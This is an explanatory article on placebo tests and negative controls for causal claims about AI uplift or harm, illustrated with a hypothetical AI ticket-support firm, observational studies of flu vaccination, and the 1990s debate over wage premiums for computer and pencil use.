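# Falsification tests for studies claiming AI uplift or harm

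## What a falsification test checks

A falsification test checks a study's causal claim by repeating its analysis in a setting where the true effect should be zero. If an effect appears anyway, something other than the supposed cause produced it, and the same thing may explain the study's main result. Economists and political scientists usually call these checks placebo tests, after the inert pills used in drug trials, while epidemiologists call them negative controls. The practice is recent in some fields. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023), in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, found no article mentioning a placebo test in seven leading political science journals before 2009, and more than 50 in 2021 alone.

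Studies claiming that AI raised output, eliminated jobs or weakened a skill compare what happened with what would have happened without AI. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so these studies need falsification tests.

In a hypothetical firm, support staff can choose whether to use an AI assistant. In the first quarter with the assistant, the staff who use it close 6 more tickets a week than those who don't, and their manager credits the assistant. Someone then checks the records from the quarter before the assistant arrived and finds that the same people were already closing 5 more tickets a week than their colleagues.

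The manager needed to know how many tickets the users would have closed in those same weeks without the assistant. That number is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people, firms or places without AI. The manager estimated it from the non-users, who were a poor comparison. Perhaps experienced staff close more tickets and are also quicker to try new software. Experience would then be a confounder, something other than AI that affects both who is exposed to AI and the outcome.

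If the firm had assigned access by lottery, experienced staff would have been split roughly equally between the two groups, and so would people who differ in ways nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between the groups would be due to either the assistant or chance, and statisticians can estimate how large a difference chance would produce. For this reason, an uplift study, meaning a study of how access to AI changes what people can do, is usually a randomised trial. A lottery can still produce unequal groups, so experimenters often check that the groups were similar beforehand. With observational data, where access was not randomised, researchers can never prove directly that confounding is absent, as Hartman and Hidalgo (2018) point out in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*; they can only look for signs of it.

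### Before, after and the gap between groups

The old records allow a better comparison than the manager's. Here are the average tickets closed per week:

| | Quarter before the assistant | Quarter after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 25 | 28 | +3 |
| Non-users | 20 | 22 | +2 |
| Gap | 5 | 6 | +1 |

Difference-in-differences is the change in an exposed group minus the change in a less exposed group over the same period. Here it is 3 minus 2, or 1 ticket a week. Many employment studies lack data on who uses AI, so they apply the same calculation to occupations, sorted by an AI exposure score that rates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is used for.

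The estimate of 1 is right only if the users would also have improved by 2 without the assistant. This is the parallel trends assumption, which states that without the treatment, both groups would have changed equally on average. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (Dette and Schumann, 2023) treats it as the method's key condition. The method still works if users were better than non-users to begin with, but not if they were already improving faster. If users would have improved by 3 anyway, the assistant had no effect, and if they would have improved by 4, it did harm.

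With records from more periods, the analyst can run an event study, which makes a separate difference-in-differences estimate for each period before and after the start date. The last quarter before the assistant was introduced serves as the base. For every other quarter, the analyst calculates how much the gap between users and non-users differs from the gap in the base quarter. The later estimates show how the effect builds or fades. The earlier ones should be near zero because nobody had the assistant yet.

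Suppose the gap in the four quarters before the assistant was 2, 3, 4 and then 5. The users' lead was growing by one ticket a quarter, so it was already on course to reach 6 without the assistant. A pre-trend is a difference in how the two groups were already changing, and in this firm it accounts for the entire estimate.

### Four things an analyst can change

Eggers and colleagues examined 110 placebo tests from four political science journals and classified them by whether the researchers had altered the outcome, the treatment (here, exposure to AI) or the population of the original analysis. They note that using a false start date can be read as substituting either an old outcome or a future treatment, so it doesn't fit neatly into one category. It is convenient to give date its own row because so many claims about AI depend on a launch date.

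| What changes | Name and definition | In the ticket firm |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Negative control outcome: an outcome AI cannot affect but the suspected confounder can | How often staff start their shifts on time |
| Exposure | Negative control exposure: a stand-in for AI use that cannot cause the outcome but is tied to the same confounder | Signing up early for a new holiday-booking app |
| Population | Placebo population: a group AI should not have affected, analysed as if it had been exposed | A branch where staff signed up for the assistant but a fault kept it switched off |
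| Date | Placebo date: a false start date for AI, set before AI could have had an effect | Pretending the assistant arrived one quarter early, which gives 5 minus 4, again an "effect" of 1 |

Eggers and colleagues use a study of Russian television by Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas as their running example. It found that Ukrainian precincts with a stronger signal for Russian news voted more heavily for pro-Russian parties in 2014. The transmitters may have stood near people who already leaned that way, so the researchers ran three placebo tests. The placebo outcome was the share of Russian speakers in each precinct, which the broadcasts could not have changed. The placebo exposure was the signal for Russian sports channels, and precincts with good sports reception were no more pro-Russian than others. The placebo population was Ukrainians with satellite television, who did not need the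 terrestrial signal. Among them, the strength of the news signal was unrelated to support for Russia.

The sports test and the holiday app test can both mislead if the placebo exposure is correlated with the real one. Early users of the app are probably also more likely to use the AI assistant. If the assistant works, they will close more tickets because of it, and the app will appear to increase the number of tickets closed even if it has no effect. Eggers and colleagues therefore advise holding the real exposure (here, use of the assistant) fixed when testing a placebo one.

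Placebo dates are the most familiar falsification test in economics. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the standard example, in which researchers look for a law's effect before it was enacted. Finding one suggests confounding. *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) describes a careful version of the test, in which the analyst removes the last few periods before the treatment began, fits the model without them, and then estimates an "effect" for those periods as though the treatment had already started.

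Repeating the exercise many times also measures how far estimates stray when nothing has happened. Coglianese and Fang (2026), in *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies*, drew random non-events, such as Nebraska in October 1998, and ran more than 134,000 event studies on them with 13 methods. No method was best in every case. The choice of state mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Estimates for Texas or Ohio varied less than those for Nevada or Alaska, perhaps because large and varied states are easier to approximate using the rest of the country.

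Scatter of this kind can also show that a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is too small. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels had reported that shark attacks in 1916 reduced Woodrow Wilson's vote in New Jersey's beach counties, and that chance alone would produce so large a difference about 1 time in 100. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall reran the analysis on 593 combinations of state and election year in which no shark had attacked anyone. They found a "significant" effect in 27% of them, where a sound method would have found one in 5%. Coastal and inland counties often diverge politically even without shark attacks.

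### Two conditions

Each of these tests works only if the true effect in the test is zero and the suspected bias can show up there. Epidemiologists have formalised both conditions for negative controls, and the ticket firm example shows how each can fail.

Suppose the analyst had chosen phone calls answered as the control outcome because the assistant handles only written tickets. If the assistant saves time on tickets, its users will have more time to answer calls, and the analyst would mistake this real effect of AI for bias. A placebo date fails in a similar way if staff hear that an assistant is coming and save hard tickets for it. Eggers and colleagues raise the same worry about a study of the American assault weapons ban and its effect on murders in Mexico, which used suicides and fatal accidents as control outcomes, because a change in the supply of guns could in principle affect suicides.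 Outcomes recorded before the treatment are safer, provided nobody acted in anticipation of it.

The second condition is easier to overlook, because a test that violates it tends to produce the result the researcher hoped for. Starting shifts on time is a good control outcome if users differ from non-users in conscientiousness. If they differ in experience instead, and experienced staff are no more punctual than anyone else, the test will detect no bias, however large the bias is. This doubt also applies, less strongly, to the satellite owners in Ukraine. They may be richer and more mobile than their neighbours, so whatever links signal strength to political leanings elsewhere could be weaker among them.

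The two conditions can conflict, because a change large enough to remove any possible effect of AI may also remove the confounder. Eggers and colleagues therefore recommend changing as little as possible. No data can settle whether the second condition holds, so the analyst has to argue for it, and few do. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Of those papers, 43.5% never specified which type of bias they were looking for, and only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias of the main comparison.

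### Passing and failing

A test fails when it finds an effect where none should exist. A failure doesn't prove that the study is biased. At the usual threshold, 1 sound study in 20 will fail by chance, and Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, list measurement error and missing data among the other possible causes of a false alarm. Still, a failure gives the reader something definite to explain. A pass has many more possible explanations. The study may be unbiased, the control may have been the wrong one for the bias in question, or two biases may have cancelled out. Very often the test was too imprecise to find anything.

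Suppose a second study also has a main estimate of 6 tickets a week. Its authors run a placebo test and get an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 4, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors to either side) runs from about −6 to 10. Because the interval includes zero, they report that the placebo effect is "not significant" and in effect treat it as zero, although they estimated it at 2. But the interval also includes 6, so the data are compatible both with no bias and with a bias that accounts for the whole result.

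Power is the chance that a test detects a bias of a given size if the bias exists. With a standard error of 4, this test has about a 32% chance of detecting a bias of 6, which is as large as the claimed effect.

Eggers and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out how much a test result should change a reader's confidence in a study. A failure multiplies the odds that the study is biased by the test's power divided by its false alarm rate. A pass multiplies the odds that the study is sound by the chance that a sound study passes divided by the chance that a biased one does. If a reader starts at even odds between no bias and a bias of 6, a failure multiplies the odds of bias by 0.32/0.05, or more than 6, and leaves the reader about 87% sure that the study is biased. A pass multiplies the odds of no bias by 0.95/0.68, or 1.4, and raises the reader's confidence in the study from 50% to 58%.

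Passing a falsification test is weaker evidence than failing it when the test has low power, which is also a common complaint about tests for pre-trends. With 95% power, a pass would be as informative as a failure. Readers can't tell from the sentence "the placebo test was insignificant" whether the test had low or high power, so they need to check the standard error.

### Equivalence tests

Hartman and Hidalgo trace the problem to the starting assumption. In an ordinary test, the researcher presumes that the design is sound and rejects that presumption only on strong evidence, so a researcher with little data passes easily. They propose that the researcher instead presume the design is flawed and require the data to show otherwise. Biostatisticians have long used equivalence tests to do this.

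The researcher first sets an equivalence range, the set of differences too small to matter. In the simplest version, the researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a bias above the range and one to rule out a bias below it. The researcher may claim that any bias is negligible only if both tests succeed. Suppose a bias of up to 3 tickets in either direction would be tolerable in the second study. The estimate of 2 is a quarter of a standard error below the upper limit, but it would have to be about 1.64 standard errors below to rule out a larger bias at the 5% level. The placebo test that seemed to pass therefore does not show that any bias is negligible.

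The test's result now depends on the range. Hartman and Hidalgo want researchers to choose it from knowledge of the subject. As a fallback, they suggest using the size of the main effect, since a larger imbalance could account for the whole result. They also suggest that researchers can avoid choosing a range by reporting the narrowest one the data support and letting readers judge it. For the second study, that range is 2 plus 1.64 times 4, or about 8.6 tickets in either direction. Dette and Schumann propose the same approach for pre-trends and suggest comparing the bound with the estimated effect. Here the bound of 8.6 is larger than the effect of 6, which puts the effect in serious doubt.

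If the study were much larger, with a placebo estimate still of 2 but a standard error of 1, it would narrowly fail the ordinary test, because 2 is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Yet the supported range would shrink to about 3.6, and a bias of that size would still leave a positive effect. The larger study would fail the ordinary test despite providing much stronger evidence for its finding. Hartman and Hidalgo describe a real example, a study of Los Angeles voters whose polling places had moved. Because the data covered millions of voters, differences too small to matter were statistically significant.

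Hartman and Hidalgo credit Hansen with a defence of ordinary placebo tests: a small sample makes the placebo test easy to pass, but it also makes the main effect hard to establish, so the researcher gains nothing. This defence works for a study claiming that AI had an effect. If a study claims that AI had no effect, a small sample makes both the placebo test easier to pass and the main claim easier to support, unless the study also uses equivalence tests for its main result. Claims of no effect are often weak. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* re-examines 135 such claims in 81 articles from top economics journals, and between 36% and 63% of the estimates behind the average claim fail even lenient equivalence tests.

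Eggers and colleagues are less enthusiastic about equivalence testing. They consider it a reasonable guard against misreading results, but argue that an imprecise placebo test provides little information whichever null hypothesis it uses. Researchers who want a clean result can also manipulate either kind of test, or run several and report the best. Eggers and colleagues recommend that researchers register their placebo tests in advance.

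### Testing for bias or measuring it

If the placebo estimate is 2, one could also subtract it from the main estimate. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed a related proposal by Miha Gazvoda in an August 2026 blog post, *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance*. Gazvoda would use the placebo result to partly adjust the main estimate instead of treating it as a pass/fail check. Gelman agreed, and wrote that biomedical researchers routinely subtract the placebo estimate. Economists, he added, subtract it when they call the method difference-in-differences, but ignore it when they call the method a placebo test and find nothing significant.

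Subtracting the full placebo estimate makes the result less precise. If the main estimate is 6 with a standard error of 2, its interval runs from about 2 to 10. Subtracting a placebo estimate of 2 with a standard error of 4 gives 4, with an interval from about −5 to 13. *Slamming the sham* (Gelman and Vákár, 2019) examined 38 experiments on magnetic fields and calcium in chick brains, each repeated with the field switched off. The switched-off runs showed only noise, and subtracting them roughly doubled the variance and changed which frequencies seemed to matter. With 38 pairs, Gelman and Vákár could estimate from the data how much of the placebo result to subtract. A single firm's rollout provides only one pair, so the amount has to come from prior knowledge. Gelman acknowledges in the post that he has no good worked example of choosing it that way.

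Rohde and Hazlett (2023), in *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes*, put the missing knowledge into a single number, *m*, the ratio of the bias in the main estimate to the bias in the placebo estimate. If AI truly has no effect on the placebo outcome, then

adjusted effect = main estimate − *m* × placebo estimate.

In the first ticket firm, the main estimate is 6 and the placebo estimate, the gap before the assistant arrived, is 5. Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that *m* is exactly 1, which gives an effect of 1. If *m* is 0.8, the effect is 2, and if *m* is 1.2, it is 0. Rohde and Hazlett propose that researchers defend a range for *m* and report every effect it implies. Here the effect is so sensitive to *m* that the range would have to be very narrow before anyone could say that the assistant helped.

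Subtracting therefore requires more than testing does. A test requires only that a bias in the main analysis also appear in the placebo analysis, but to subtract it, the analyst must know how large the bias is in one analysis relative to the other. A commenter on Gelman's post made the related objection that correcting for a pre-trend doesn't remove the need for falsification, because the corrected estimate needs its own placebo test on still earlier data. In the ticket firm, subtracting the widening of one ticket a quarter leaves an effect of zero, but that result assumes the gap would have kept widening at the same pace, and four quarters of records are little evidence for that.

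## Flu vaccination and deaths before the flu season

In the 1990s and early 2000s, epidemiologists reported that flu vaccination roughly halved older people's risk of dying in winter. Their evidence came from cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. Most used electronic health records to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people. *Mortality benefits of influenza vaccination in elderly people* (Simonsen, Taylor and colleagues, 2007) argued that the figure could not be right. Flu causes about 5% of winter deaths among older Americans, so even a perfect vaccine could lower the total by only about 5%, roughly a tenth of the reduction the cohort studies reported.

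Randomised trials could have settled whether the vaccine prevents deaths, but few had enrolled people over 70, who account for about three quarters of flu deaths. The largest placebo trial, in the Netherlands, had 1,838 volunteers, far too few to measure an effect on deaths. Once health authorities recommended the vaccine for all older people, giving some of them a placebo became hard to justify. That left researchers with observational data, in which healthier people may have been more likely to get the vaccine.

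### The test

Lisa Jackson, Michael Jackson and colleagues (2006) used death before the flu season as a negative control outcome in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*. People get the vaccine in autumn and flu usually arrives later, so for some weeks there are almost no flu deaths for the vaccine to prevent. The researchers used the records of a Seattle health plan to follow 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years. They calculated a relative risk before, during and after each flu season, which is the risk among vaccinated people divided by the risk among unvaccinated people. A value of 1 means no difference. Brackets show 95% intervals.

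| | Before the season | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) |
| Hospital admission for pneumonia or flu | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

Vaccinated people had their largest advantage before the flu arrived, when their risk of death was 61% lower, compared with 44% lower during the season. If the vaccine explained the difference in deaths, the relative risk would be close to 1 before and after the season and lower only while flu was circulating. The confidence intervals are narrow, so chance is not a plausible explanation, and the pre-season bias is large enough to account for the entire apparent benefit.

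Cohort studies typically adjust for people's health using the diagnosis codes in their medical records, but this made the problem worse. Vaccinated people had more recorded diagnoses and so appeared sicker, and adjusting for the codes increased the vaccine's apparent benefit, including before the flu season. A diagnosis code shows that someone has heart disease but gives little information about how frail they are. The same group ran a companion study of 252 people who had died during a flu season and 572 others of similar age, described in the University of Bristol's *Benefits of flu vaccine substantially overestimated says study*. People who needed help with tasks such as walking or bathing were more likely to die and less likely to have had the vaccine.

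A pre-season comparison can also show when an adjustment works. In 2008, the medical news publisher MDedge reported on a later study, led by Michael Jackson, in which the vaccine at first appeared to cut pneumonia by 40% before the flu season. Almost all of this false effect disappeared after the researchers controlled for how frail and sick patients were.

Simonsen and colleagues found similar warning signs in other published studies. They compared settings where the vaccine should have prevented more deaths with settings where it should have prevented fewer:

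| Should prevent more | Apparent cut in deaths | Should prevent fewer | Apparent cut in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine matched the circulating strains (1996–97) | 60% | Vaccine matched poorly (1997–98) | 39% |
| Nursing homes with a flu outbreak | 75% | Nursing homes without one | 82% |
| People aged 65–74 | 2% | People aged 80 and over | 31% |

The poorly matched vaccine served as a negative control exposure. It did nothing to prevent flu illness in a trial of young adults that year, yet it appeared to prevent 39% of winter deaths among older people. The homes without outbreaks were close to a placebo population. The age comparison is weaker evidence because it depends on older immune systems responding less well to vaccines, and the true effect in the oldest group may not be zero.

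*Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* (Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder, 2015) later reviewed 23 studies that had reported results for months outside the flu season. Nine still showed a significant "effect" in those months after adjustment. Others may have had too little data to detect a bias.

### Why the control has to share the same causes

In 2010, Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen formalized the reasoning behind these tests using causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. In the flu case, frailty has an arrow to vaccination, because frail people get the vaccine less often, and arrows to death before and during the season. Vaccination may have an arrow to death during the season, which is the effect under study, but it has none to death before the season. If vaccination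 and pre-season death are still associated, something else must link them. Frailty is the obvious candidate, and it would also distort the in-season comparison.

This inference depends on U-comparability, where U stands for the unmeasured common causes of the exposure and the outcome. A negative control outcome is U-comparable if it shares the same unmeasured causes with the exposure as the main outcome does. The control comparison is then confounded exactly when the main comparison is.

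Often the overlap is only partial. In *Negative controls*, Penning de Vries and Groenwold use a simple model with two unmeasured causes. In flu terms, these could be frailty and social isolation, each raising the risk of death during the season by one unit per point. Suppose vaccinated people score *a*₁ points lower on frailty and *a*₂ points lower on isolation, and the control outcome responds to the two traits with strengths *b*₁ and *b*₂. Then, ignoring the minus signs,

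bias in the main comparison = *a*₁ + *a*₂

association in the control comparison = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂.

If vaccinated people are one point lower on both traits, the main bias is 2. A control that responds only to frailty (*b*₁ = 1, *b*₂ = 0) shows an association of 1, so it reveals only half of the bias. If the groups differ only in isolation, the same control shows no association, and the study passes despite a bias of 1. A control that responds to the traits in opposite directions (1 and −1) shows no association even when the bias is 2. The test can also give a false alarm if something affects only the control.

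Critics thought the pre-season test had given a false alarm, because the bias it detected might affect autumn deaths but disappear by the time flu arrives. Someone who dies in October has had less opportunity to get the vaccine, and doctors may not offer it to a patient who is close to death.

Almost no seasonal flu circulated in the United States in the 2009–10 season, so the seasonal vaccine had almost nothing to prevent, which made it possible to check the critics' explanation. In *Further Evidence for Bias in Observational Studies of Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness*, Michael Jackson, Yu and colleagues (2013) analysed deaths among older members of seven American health plans. They used hazard ratios, which can be read much like relative risks. If the critics were right, the ratio should have been below 1 in autumn and close to 1 in winter. It was 0.65 in autumn, 0.80 in winter and 0.84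 in summer.

The year was unusual because the pandemic H1N1 strain circulated that autumn. But the strain killed few older people, many of whom had antibodies from related strains that circulated before 1957, and adjusting for the separate pandemic vaccine barely changed the results. It is hard for the critics to explain why vaccinated people were 20% less likely to die in a winter when their vaccine could not have helped them.

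The ratio moved towards 1 over the year, as it had in the 2006 study. Michael Jackson and colleagues suggest that the frailest people, most of them unvaccinated, die first. The surviving unvaccinated people would then be healthier on average, and more like the vaccinated group.

### Why correcting the bias is harder than finding it

An obvious next step is to remove the bias. Because relative risks combine by multiplication, the analyst would divide the in-season figure by an off-season one:

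| Measure of bias | Calculation | Implied effect of the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Before the season | 0.56 / 0.39 = 1.44 | 44% more deaths |
| After the season | 0.56 / 0.74 = 0.76 | 24% fewer deaths |

Neither estimate is believable. The vaccine is very unlikely to have raised deaths by 44%, and a 24% reduction is still about five times what a perfect vaccine could achieve.

Each calculation assumes that the bias during the season was the same as in the comparison period. *On negative outcome control of unobserved confounding as a generalization of difference-in-differences* (Sofer, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) treats corrections of this type as an extension of difference-in-differences, which usually rests on the same assumption. In the flu data the bias was fading, so the pre-season figure overstates the bias during the season and the post-season figure understates it. The bias could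 also shrink at the ticket firm from the previous section. If the slowest non-users quit after the assistant arrived, the old gap between users and non-users would overstate the later bias, and subtracting it would make the assistant look worse than it was.

Averaging the two off-season figures gives a corrected relative risk that depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 0.39 and 0.74 is 0.565, which gives a corrected relative risk of 0.99. The geometric average, a natural choice for ratios, is 0.54, which gives 1.04. The two results differ by about 5 percentage points, as much as the largest benefit the vaccine could have.

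Some researchers have made such corrections anyway. According to Simonsen and colleagues, Mangtani and colleagues found a relative risk of 0.8 among patients in England and Wales both while flu was circulating and in the adjacent months, and concluded that the vaccine prevented 0% of deaths from all causes. Lisa Jackson and colleagues declined to calculate a corrected figure for pneumonia admissions because the intervals were wide and they were unsure how to measure the remaining bias. Simonsen and colleagues recommend using off-season results to detect bias but advise against using them to correct most cohort studies.

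The year without seasonal flu, 2009–10, allows a better estimate of Rohde and Hazlett's *m*, the ratio of the main bias to the placebo bias. The vaccine had no effect that year, so the hazard ratios of 0.65 in autumn and 0.80 in winter both reflect bias alone. Because these are hazard ratios, *m* has to be calculated on their logarithms. It is log 0.80 / log 0.65, or about 0.52, which means that about half the autumn bias remained in winter.

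In 2007–08, an ordinary flu year, Michael Jackson and colleagues found hazard ratios of 0.44 before the season and 0.62 during it. If the bias were constant, the corrected ratio would be 0.62/0.44 = 1.41, another implausible harm. With *m* at 0.52, the expected winter bias is 0.44 raised to the power 0.52, or 0.65, and the corrected ratio is 0.62/0.65 = 0.95. That is a 5% reduction in deaths, which is at least possible. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.86 to 1.04 if the four estimates are treated as independent, so the result is compatible both with no benefit and with a reduction of about 14%, nearly three times the possible maximum. The calculation also assumes that the bias faded in the same proportion in both years, although it was much weaker before the season in 2009.

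The vaccine may still prevent some flu deaths. Two of Simonsen's team had compared older patients in hospital with confirmed flu to similar patients with a different respiratory virus. They estimated that vaccination prevented 29% of flu admissions, with an interval from 2% to 48%. If it prevented the same share of flu deaths, total winter deaths would fall by about 1.5%, which is far too small to distinguish from a bias of this size. Simonsen and colleagues recommended that older people keep getting the vaccine while researchers looked for better evidence.

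### Using two negative controls

An analyst with only one negative control usually has to guess *m*. Proximal causal inference is a family of methods that use a second control to estimate the relationship from the data. A made-up example with simple linear relationships shows the idea.

Suppose that vaccinated people have 10 fewer deaths per 1,000 than unvaccinated people during the flu season, and 5 fewer injuries per 1,000 before it. The vaccine doesn't prevent injuries, so injuries are a negative control outcome, and the gap in injuries must come from frailty. To estimate how many deaths the vaccine prevented, the analyst still needs to know how large a gap in deaths the same difference in frailty would produce.

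The second control is a negative control exposure, here whether each person had a dental check-up in the previous year. Among people with the same vaccination status, those who had a check-up have 2 fewer injuries and 3.6 fewer deaths per 1,000. If check-ups prevent neither deaths nor injuries but frail people are more likely to miss them, frailty must account for both differences, so it adds 1.8 deaths for every injury it adds. The 5 fewer injuries among vaccinated people therefore correspond to 9 fewer deaths due to frailty, which leaves 1 death per 1,000 that the vaccine prevented.

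The general method uses a "confounding bridge", a function of the control outcome that changes with the confounder in the same way as the main outcome. The second control helps to identify this function. The relationships between the variables don't have to be straight lines.

The controls work only if the vaccine does not affect injuries, check-ups do not affect injuries or deaths, and no hidden cause links these variables other than the confounder that the controls stand in for. If check-ups did prevent 0.8 of the 3.6 deaths, perhaps because dentists spotted serious illnesses, the correct rate would be 1.4 deaths per injury. Frailty would then explain 7 of the 10 deaths, and the vaccine would have prevented 3 per 1,000 instead of 1.

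Both controls must also carry enough information about the confounder. When all the variables are categorical, the confounder can't have more categories than either control. A yes/no record of dental check-ups can therefore account for two levels of frailty but not three. The analyst can combine several controls to get more categories, but then has to defend the no-effect assumption for each of them.

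Timing sometimes makes that assumption easier to defend. A webinar from the Sentinel Initiative, the US Food and Drug Administration's drug-safety monitoring programme, gives the example of air pollution and health. Pollution cannot affect health at an earlier date, so future pollution and past health can serve as the two controls. But past health could still influence where people live, and therefore how much pollution they breathe later.

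Penning de Vries and Groenwold simulated cases where the conditions fail. In some, the proximal estimate was considerably more biased than the raw comparison. They also cite a 2020 study by Vlassis and colleagues in which the raw comparison was consistently less biased.

More data will not necessarily reveal the problem. In another example, Penning de Vries and Groenwold construct two models in which a supposed negative control affects the outcome. The true effect of the exposure is 1 in the first model and −1 in the second, but both models produce exactly the same pattern of data, with no correlation between exposure and outcome. An analyst therefore could not tell from the data whether the exposure helped or harmed.

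They suggest that researchers may sometimes do better with weaker assumptions that yield a range of possible effects. For the 2006 flu figures, an analyst could assume only that the bias faded steadily, so that its size during the season lay between its sizes before and after. The vaccine's effect would then lie between a 24% cut in deaths and a 44% increase, before allowing for chance. That range is too wide to be much use for a vaccine that could lower winter deaths by about 5% at most.

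## Comparing AI users with non-users

The flu researchers tested for bias by substituting a different outcome. In the 1990s, economists arguing about office computers kept the outcome and substituted a different exposure. Their dispute is a close precedent for studies that compare AI users with non-users.

Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, estimated that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10–15% more than similar workers who did not. If computer use caused the difference, its spread could explain a third to a half of the rise in the payoff to education during the 1980s.

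Krueger's 1991 working paper draws mainly on the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey that asked about computer use in October 1984 and October 1989. More than 13,000 workers in each round also reported their pay. Computer users' advantage in 1989 depended on which non-users Krueger compared them with:

| Characteristics held constant | Extra hourly pay of computer users, 1989 |
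|---|---|
| None | 38.4% |
| Education, experience, sex, union membership and other personal details | 20.6% |
| The same, plus broad occupation | 17.6% |
| The same, with detailed occupation instead | 13.9% |
| The same, plus industry | 11.4% |

The premium shrinks as the workers being compared become more similar, so controlling for characteristics the survey did not record might shrink it further. But controlling for occupation could also remove part of a real effect, as Krueger pointed out, because computer skills may help people get into better-paid occupations.

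Krueger knew that employers might have given computers to people who would have earned more anyway. One of his arguments against this was that the wage premium for computer use rose slightly over five years, while the share of workers using a computer rose from 25% to 37%. The newer users were presumably less exceptional than the first, so a premium due to selection should have fallen. But college graduates' earnings advantage over high school graduates also rose, from 38% in 1979 to 55% in 1989. If employers were paying more for education, they may also have been paying more for abilities that no survey recorded, which would have helped keep a premium due to selection from falling.

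Krueger also looked at home computer use, which should have little effect on what an employer pays, although people who use a computer at home may resemble those who use one at work. In 1989, people who used a computer only at work earned about 18% more than people who used none, while people who used one only at home earned 7% more. Krueger tentatively concluded that using a computer at work did raise pay. For selection to explain the whole work premium, it would have to be about 2.5 times as strong for work computers as for home computers.

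### Pencils, telephones and chairs

DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, analyzed three large German surveys that recorded the tools people used at work. They confirmed that the wage premium for computer use in Germany was very similar to the American one. They also estimated the premiums for using a calculator, a telephone, or a pen or pencil, and for working while sitting down. In the 1991–92 survey, computer users earned about 19% more than similar non-users, and the other four premiums were about 14–16%.

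Using a pencil is unlikely to raise pay by 14%, because almost everyone can use one and employers have no reason to pay extra for the skill. But people who use pencils or telephones at work, or who sit while working, often have office jobs, and controlling for education and experience evidently did not capture everything that makes those jobs better paid. The same kind of selection could explain why computer users earn more. It would account for the entire computer premium if it were only about a third stronger for computer use than for pencil use.

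Home computers and pencils give different results because they share different causes with computer use at work. People decide for themselves whether to use a computer at home, but an employer usually decides who gets one at work, and that decision depends heavily on the job. Krueger's second dataset, which followed people who had been in high school in 1980, also suggests this difference. Among workers who had not studied beyond high school, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a school test were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use a computer for recreation, but only 2.7 points more likely to use one at work. Academic ability therefore played only a small part in who used a computer at work. This made home computer use a poor guide to that selection, whereas pencil use, like computer use at work, depended on the job.

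Krueger's own results contained a hint of this. Among the tasks people did on work computers, e-mail was associated with the highest pay, and he suggested that this was because senior executives often used it.

When several negative controls disagree, an analyst can easily favour the most convenient one. Bots and colleagues mention ranking the controls in advance, by how well they meet the assumptions, as an option. They also warn that pooled results can average out to no bias even when the individual controls indicate bias.

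### What the pencils left open

The pencil premium doesn't show how much of the computer premium is bias. If selection into computer use was half as strong as selection into pencil use, computers still raised pay by more than 10%. In *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, Spitz-Oener (2007) complained that research on computers and wages had effectively stopped after the pencil result, even though that result only suggested that the computer premium was entirely due to selection.

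Spitz-Oener repeated the analysis on the 1998–99 round of the same German survey, which covered more than 30,000 people. With the other tools in the regression, the computer premium was still about 15%. The pencil premium had disappeared, and people who used a telephone at work now earned less than those who didn't.

A negative control exposure is useful only while it is subject to the same selection as the exposure being studied. By 1998–99, 57% of West German employees used a computer. If office workers had moved from paper to screens, using a pencil no longer marked someone as an office worker, so the loss of the pencil premium is weak evidence against selection into computer use. Calculators and sitting down, which may have remained better markers of office work, still carried significant premiums.

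Spitz-Oener suggests that the computer premium survived because computers take over routine tasks and leave people with more analytical and interpersonal work, which employers pay for. Computer users' work had shifted strongly towards such tasks since 1979, while pencil users' work had not. Adding measures of people's tasks to the regression reduced the computer premium by another 30%. That fits the explanation, but it would also happen if employers gave computers to people who already had analytical jobs.

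*Computers and the Wage Structure* questions the size of the premium because it equals the return to about two years of schooling, and the average user is unlikely to need two years of training to use a computer at work.

Some researchers followed the same workers as they started or stopped using computers, and got mixed results. This design removes fixed differences between people, but it can still mislead if employers begin to pay more for abilities that computer users already had. DiNardo and Pischke thought this might explain why studies in Britain, where pay inequality had widened, gave different results from studies in France, where it had not. The design can also understate a real effect, because employers rarely cut someone's pay when that person stops using a computer.

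Computers could have changed wages even if the true wage premium for using one were zero. They might raise demand for all graduates, even those who never use one, and a comparison of users with non-users would miss this. In *Computing Inequality*, Autor, Katz and Krueger (1998) attributed most of the growth in demand for college-educated workers to rapid skill upgrading within industries. Spitz-Oener cites this finding as evidence for the broader effect. The pencil test applies only to the premium for individual users.

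### Choosing a negative control exposure

A negative control exposure must not itself affect the outcome, and people must have it for the same reasons they have the real exposure.

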